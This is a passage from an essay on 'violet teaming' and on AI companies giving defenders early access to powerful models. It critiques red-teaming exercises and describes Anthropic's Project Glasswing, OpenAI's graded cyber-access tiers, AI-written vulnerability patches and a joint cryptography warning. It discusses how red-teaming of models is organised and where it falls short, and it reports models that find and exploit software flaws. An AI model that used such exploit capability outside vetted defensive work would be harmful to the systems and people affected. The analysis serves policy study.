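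The order of the sessions may also have introduced bias. Batalis and colleagues told participants about the whole sequence at the start, and they believe people discussed misuse more candidly because they knew they would have a chance to fix the problems. They may be right, but the participants were judging a capability they had just recommended, and people tend to go easy on their own ideas. The finding that the capability was of little use for designing pathogens would be more convincing if a separate group had played the attackers.

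The format also rests on the assumption that the technology will go ahead. The third session was about how to implement the capability safely, and nobody was assigned to argue that the government should leave it alone. Batalis and colleagues defend this by arguing that discussing only risks can lead people to dismiss useful technologies too early. They recommend the method for technologies that are in demand regardless of their risks and are neither too speculative to assess nor too established to change. That restriction is sensible, and it means the method is poorly suited to deciding whether to build something at all.

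Batalis and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had put violet teaming into practice before their workshop. Whether this is true depends on the definition. Titus and Russell had already described the military research program as funding violet methods, and under Ovadya's definition, the obvious place to look for precedents is company programs that give defenders early access to models. The workshop itself would not meet Ovadya's definition, because the participants did not test a model or build a defensive tool. The report cites Titus and Russell for the concept but does not cite Ovadya, and it lists being potentially more theoretical than red teaming as an advantage of violet teaming.

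The part of the 2023 idea that survives is its concern with institutions, which the workshop handled well. It treated false alarms and lost confidence as harms to a public health system rather than as faults in a model. Under Ovadya's approach, the next step would be to build the verification procedure or a tamper detector and try it in a working laboratory.

### Critics who wanted broader red teaming

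Other researchers also concluded that testing models was too narrow, but most of them proposed improving red teaming rather than adding another color-named approach. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises, including the one for GPT-4, and surveyed the research literature. They found no agreement on what red teaming should cover or how to judge its success. In some exercises, people working under time limits kept returning to easily produced harms, so harder ones could go untested. Organizers published specific examples of harmful behavior for only half of the exercises.

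Feffer and colleagues argue that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer. They propose a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, for example, organizers should state which version of the model they are testing and how much risk is acceptable. Afterward, they should say who will make the fixes and how anyone will check that they work. The list doesn't mention violet teaming, but Ovadya's proposal would benefit from the last two questions, since it is vague about who must act on a finding.

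In a 2025 study with the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Data & Society researchers observed that public red-teaming events let people test finished systems but not influence systems still in development. They want people's everyday experience of harm to shape AI early on, and want red teams to examine both a model and the company that builds it. Their bibliography lists neither Ovadya nor Titus.

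One of their criticisms still applies to violet teaming. They object to treating AI as an outside force that society needs protection from, because people make AI and could make it differently. A program that builds defenses against each new model takes the model as given. Ovadya partly answers this, since he wanted governance as well as resilience, but an incubator run by an AI company would be under little pressure to ask whether the company should release the model. The workshop is open to a related objection, because it brought in many kinds of experts but no members of the general public.

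The exception is *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), which mentions violet teaming approvingly in one sentence. It cites Titus and Russell and describes violet teaming as combining red teaming's ability to find risks with blue teaming's focus on solutions, which purple teaming already does. This description leaves out both the public good and the use of the same AI system.

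They propose applying red teaming to the whole life of a system, from the first idea to its retirement, in addition to testing the model. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, a question the workshop format leaves out. The framework is untested, and they acknowledge that coordinating it would be difficult and that some computer security practices may not carry over to AI. The proposal is not fully independent of the Data & Society study, because Majumdar and Pendleton belong to the nonprofit that collaborated on that study.

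Majumdar and colleagues support coordinated disclosure, a system borrowed from software security, and this is the part of their work most useful for Ovadya's purposes. People who find a flaw would report it in a standard form to a central body, which would send the report to everyone who had signed up to hear about that kind of problem. Majumdar and colleagues have AI companies and government agencies in mind, but a bank or a public health laboratory could also sign up. It could then learn about a new kind of fraud or tampering in time to prepare, even if it had never heard of the red team that found it.

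## Early access for defenders, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI companies have run several programs that resemble Ovadya's early-access incubator, nearly all of them in computer security. Anthropic and OpenAI do not call this work violet teaming, so the comparison is an interpretation. How well it holds depends on whether testing revealed the threat, whether defenders got the model before everyone else, whether they protected a public good or only software, and who chose the defenders.

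### Detecting text written by AI

Ovadya's thread gave detection tools as an example of what defenders might build. OpenAI had released one six weeks earlier, on 31 January 2023, a classifier that estimated whether a person or an AI model had written a text. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones, according to OpenAI's figures in The FPS Review's *OpenAI Shelves AI Classifier for “Low Rate of Accuracy”*. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July, citing its "low rate of accuracy" in a note on *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

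Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through such a tool, and AI wrote 200 of them. At those rates the tool flags 52 of the 200 and also 72 human-written essays, so most of the accusations are false. Ordinary essays may have been easier to classify than OpenAI's challenge set, but a detector needs to be far better than this before a teacher can act on it. Universities were already using other detectors by then. Turnitin's had checked 65 million essays in three months, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023). Even a 1% false positive rate at that volume would produce hundreds of thousands of false accusations.

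Schools had no head start, because ChatGPT had been public for two months when the classifier appeared. But unlike most of the later programs, the tool was aimed at the kind of harm Ovadya had in mind.

Watermarking removes some of the guesswork from detecting AI-written text. The developer makes the model favor certain words in a hidden pattern, and a checking program looks for the pattern. But rewriting the text can weaken the watermark, and the method covers only models whose developers take part. In 2026 anyone can run a capable open-weight model without a watermark, so text without one may still be AI-written. And as the fraud illustration showed, knowing that AI wrote a letter is little help in judging whether the letter is honest.

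### Project Glasswing

The closest match to the incubator came three years after the thread. While testing a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that it could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

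Anthropic decided against a general release of the model. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), which began on 7 April, it gave eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access for defensive work. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

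Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public nine weeks later, on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The model, Fable 5, blocked some high-risk security requests and sent them to an older model, so attackers did not fully catch up with defenders that day. The more important deadline for defenders was the arrival of similar models without such safeguards. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models this capable within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

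That June announcement also added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. They joined eight weeks after the large technology companies. A water utility probably has fewer security engineers than Microsoft and needs more time to use what the model finds, so this sequence gave the longest head start to the organizations best able to manage without it. However, when Microsoft fixes its software, it also protects the utilities that use it.

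Partners that owned the code they were checking had impressive early results. Anthropic's update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

One result closely resembled the fraud example. Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. A single success does not show how many legitimate payments the same method would delay.

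### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The results were much weaker for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws before publication had not run out, some patches appear without a public notice, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

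By November the backlog had grown. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine published his count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic had not replied to a request for comment by publication.

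Anthropic's own total is higher. Its dashboard, updated on 2 November, listed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched (Anthropic, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the totals differ because the dashboard counts every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, while Garrity counted only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick adds that neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Garrity's count therefore understates what the project achieved, but even by Anthropic's figure, maintainers had patched only about one reported flaw in eight.

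Garrity's analysis, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also shows that the ledger grew by 4,613 entries from September to November, while entries marked fixed rose by 15 and entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity treats the duplicates as a failure. They may be good for users, since someone else may already have fixed the flaw. They also suggest that other people are finding the same flaws, and some of those people could be attackers.

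Garrity found evidence of attacks using only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and argues that the company exaggerated the danger. But successful early disclosure would also keep that number low, so it does not show whether the company exaggerated.

Too few people are available to check reports and write repairs. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service scans projects for free at their maintainers' request, but leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 published reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described vulnerabilities of low severity.

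AI can also write patches, though not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complex flaws under varied instructions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed only some of the routes, or passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. The sample was small and deliberately hard, and the developers of both models have since released stronger ones.

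Companies repairing their own code did much better than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's commercial scanning tool used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The objection that flaws are found faster than they are fixed is therefore strongest where nobody is paid to fix them, which is the funding gap in Ovadya's original proposal. Anthropic's initial funding did little to close that gap because the credits, which cannot pay volunteers, were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations. Anthropic's later $35 million fund, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), includes patching among its purposes but also consists of credits.

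### OpenAI's graded access

OpenAI at first gave the defenders in its program a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less often, rather than early access to the model. It had already released GPT-5.5 to the public two weeks before it published *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) in May.

The program has three levels. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write working attack code for a published flaw. For vetted defenders, the model writes the code so they can check whether a repair works, but it will not attack a live system. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to a smaller group for authorized security tests, and this model will also attack live systems. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable.

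The incubator did not settle how many safeguards a shared model should keep. Grading access by task is a practical answer. If the vetting works, defenders can generate the attacks they need without all of them getting the most permissive version. Grading also lets more people in. Neowin contrasted the few companies that had Mythos with the thousands of developers to whom OpenAI had given access to an earlier security model.

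In November, OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's approach. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes, and the company rated the model's abilities "Critical" on its own risk scale. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first, because it could greatly increase cyberattacks if misused. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reported that the model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, and that Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports. On *Daybreak*, the page for its wider security program, OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits.

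Anthropic moved toward OpenAI's approach in turn. In October it divided its program for security professionals into three levels of access and placed the Glasswing partners in one of them.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

A head start is useful only if defenders can finish some of their work before it ends. Patching helps, but each patch fixes one flaw, and attackers can study a published patch to find machines that still lack it. Removing a whole class of flaws at once is a more lasting defense.

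In June, Anthropic said that one defensive use of a model like Mythos Preview is rebuilding old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent many common errors by design. Grants from the $35 million fund will also go to open-source projects that want to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic had not yet named any recipients when it announced the fund in August.

Mathematical proofs about code could also ease the backlog. A test checks only the inputs somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every input within its stated limits. For example, a proof might establish that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, but it would not detect a badly designed login page. If AI made such proofs easy to produce, maintainers would receive fewer lists of suspected flaws and more code they could trust.

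### The warning about encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics.

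In this case, red teaming found a threat to encryption, which banks, hospitals and private correspondence all rely on. Encryption is closer to a public good than any single program is. Most defenders received only a warning, without access to a model, but they can fix the problem without one because the replacement standards already exist and need to be installed. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline for doing this from several years away to the first half of 2027. Smaller organizations will probably take longer, and they have to set their priorities without knowing which encryption methods are weak.

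Withholding the details is reasonable while so many systems remain exposed, but secrecy also leaves people unsure how serious the threat is. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described a week in which even security experts struggled to judge this. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, yet the same day it and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat." Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and a US official felt it necessary to deny that bank accounts were being drained. Participants in the biosurveillance workshop had worried about a similar loss of confidence.

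### Who gets protected

| Case | Did testing reveal the threat? | Did defenders get the model first? | What did the work protect? | Who chose the defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, 2023 | No, ChatGPT was already in use | No | Schools and readers, poorly | Nobody, the tool was public |
| Project Glasswing, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Mostly software | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's access program, 2026 | Yes, for GPT-6 Cyber | Not GPT-5.5, but GPT-6 Cyber | Software | OpenAI |

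| Encryption warning, 2026 | Yes | No, the US government got a warning | Encryption that everyone uses | The companies chose whom to tell |

The right-hand column is the most troubling one for people who share Ovadya's view of governance. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies compete, so choosing which of them can safely be trusted with a model also gives those companies a market advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI also earn money from the customers they vet.

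Anthropic gave a public reason for its choices in June, estimating that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion is sensible, but it favors large organizations and harms that are easy to count. In April, Anthropic also suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work. An assembly of the kind Ovadya proposes could set that body's priorities.

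The $100 million, the $35 million and the $1 billion in credits are all for cybersecurity, and neither company's program sets aside a comparable sum for courts, schools or public trust. Hospitals and water companies joined Glasswing to protect their software. Full Fact's tools and Community Notes, which try to keep what people read accurate, came from outside these programs.

Software is a practical place to start because a flaw in a program usually has an owner who can change the code, and a test can show whether the change worked. Nobody owns public trust, and researchers disagree about how to measure it. The bank that stopped the $1.5 million transfer falls between these two cases. It had the payment records, a direct interest in preventing the loss, and a model that could read the evidence. Other institutions with good records and a clear measure of harm, such as benefits offices facing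 forged applications, would be reasonable places to try early access next.
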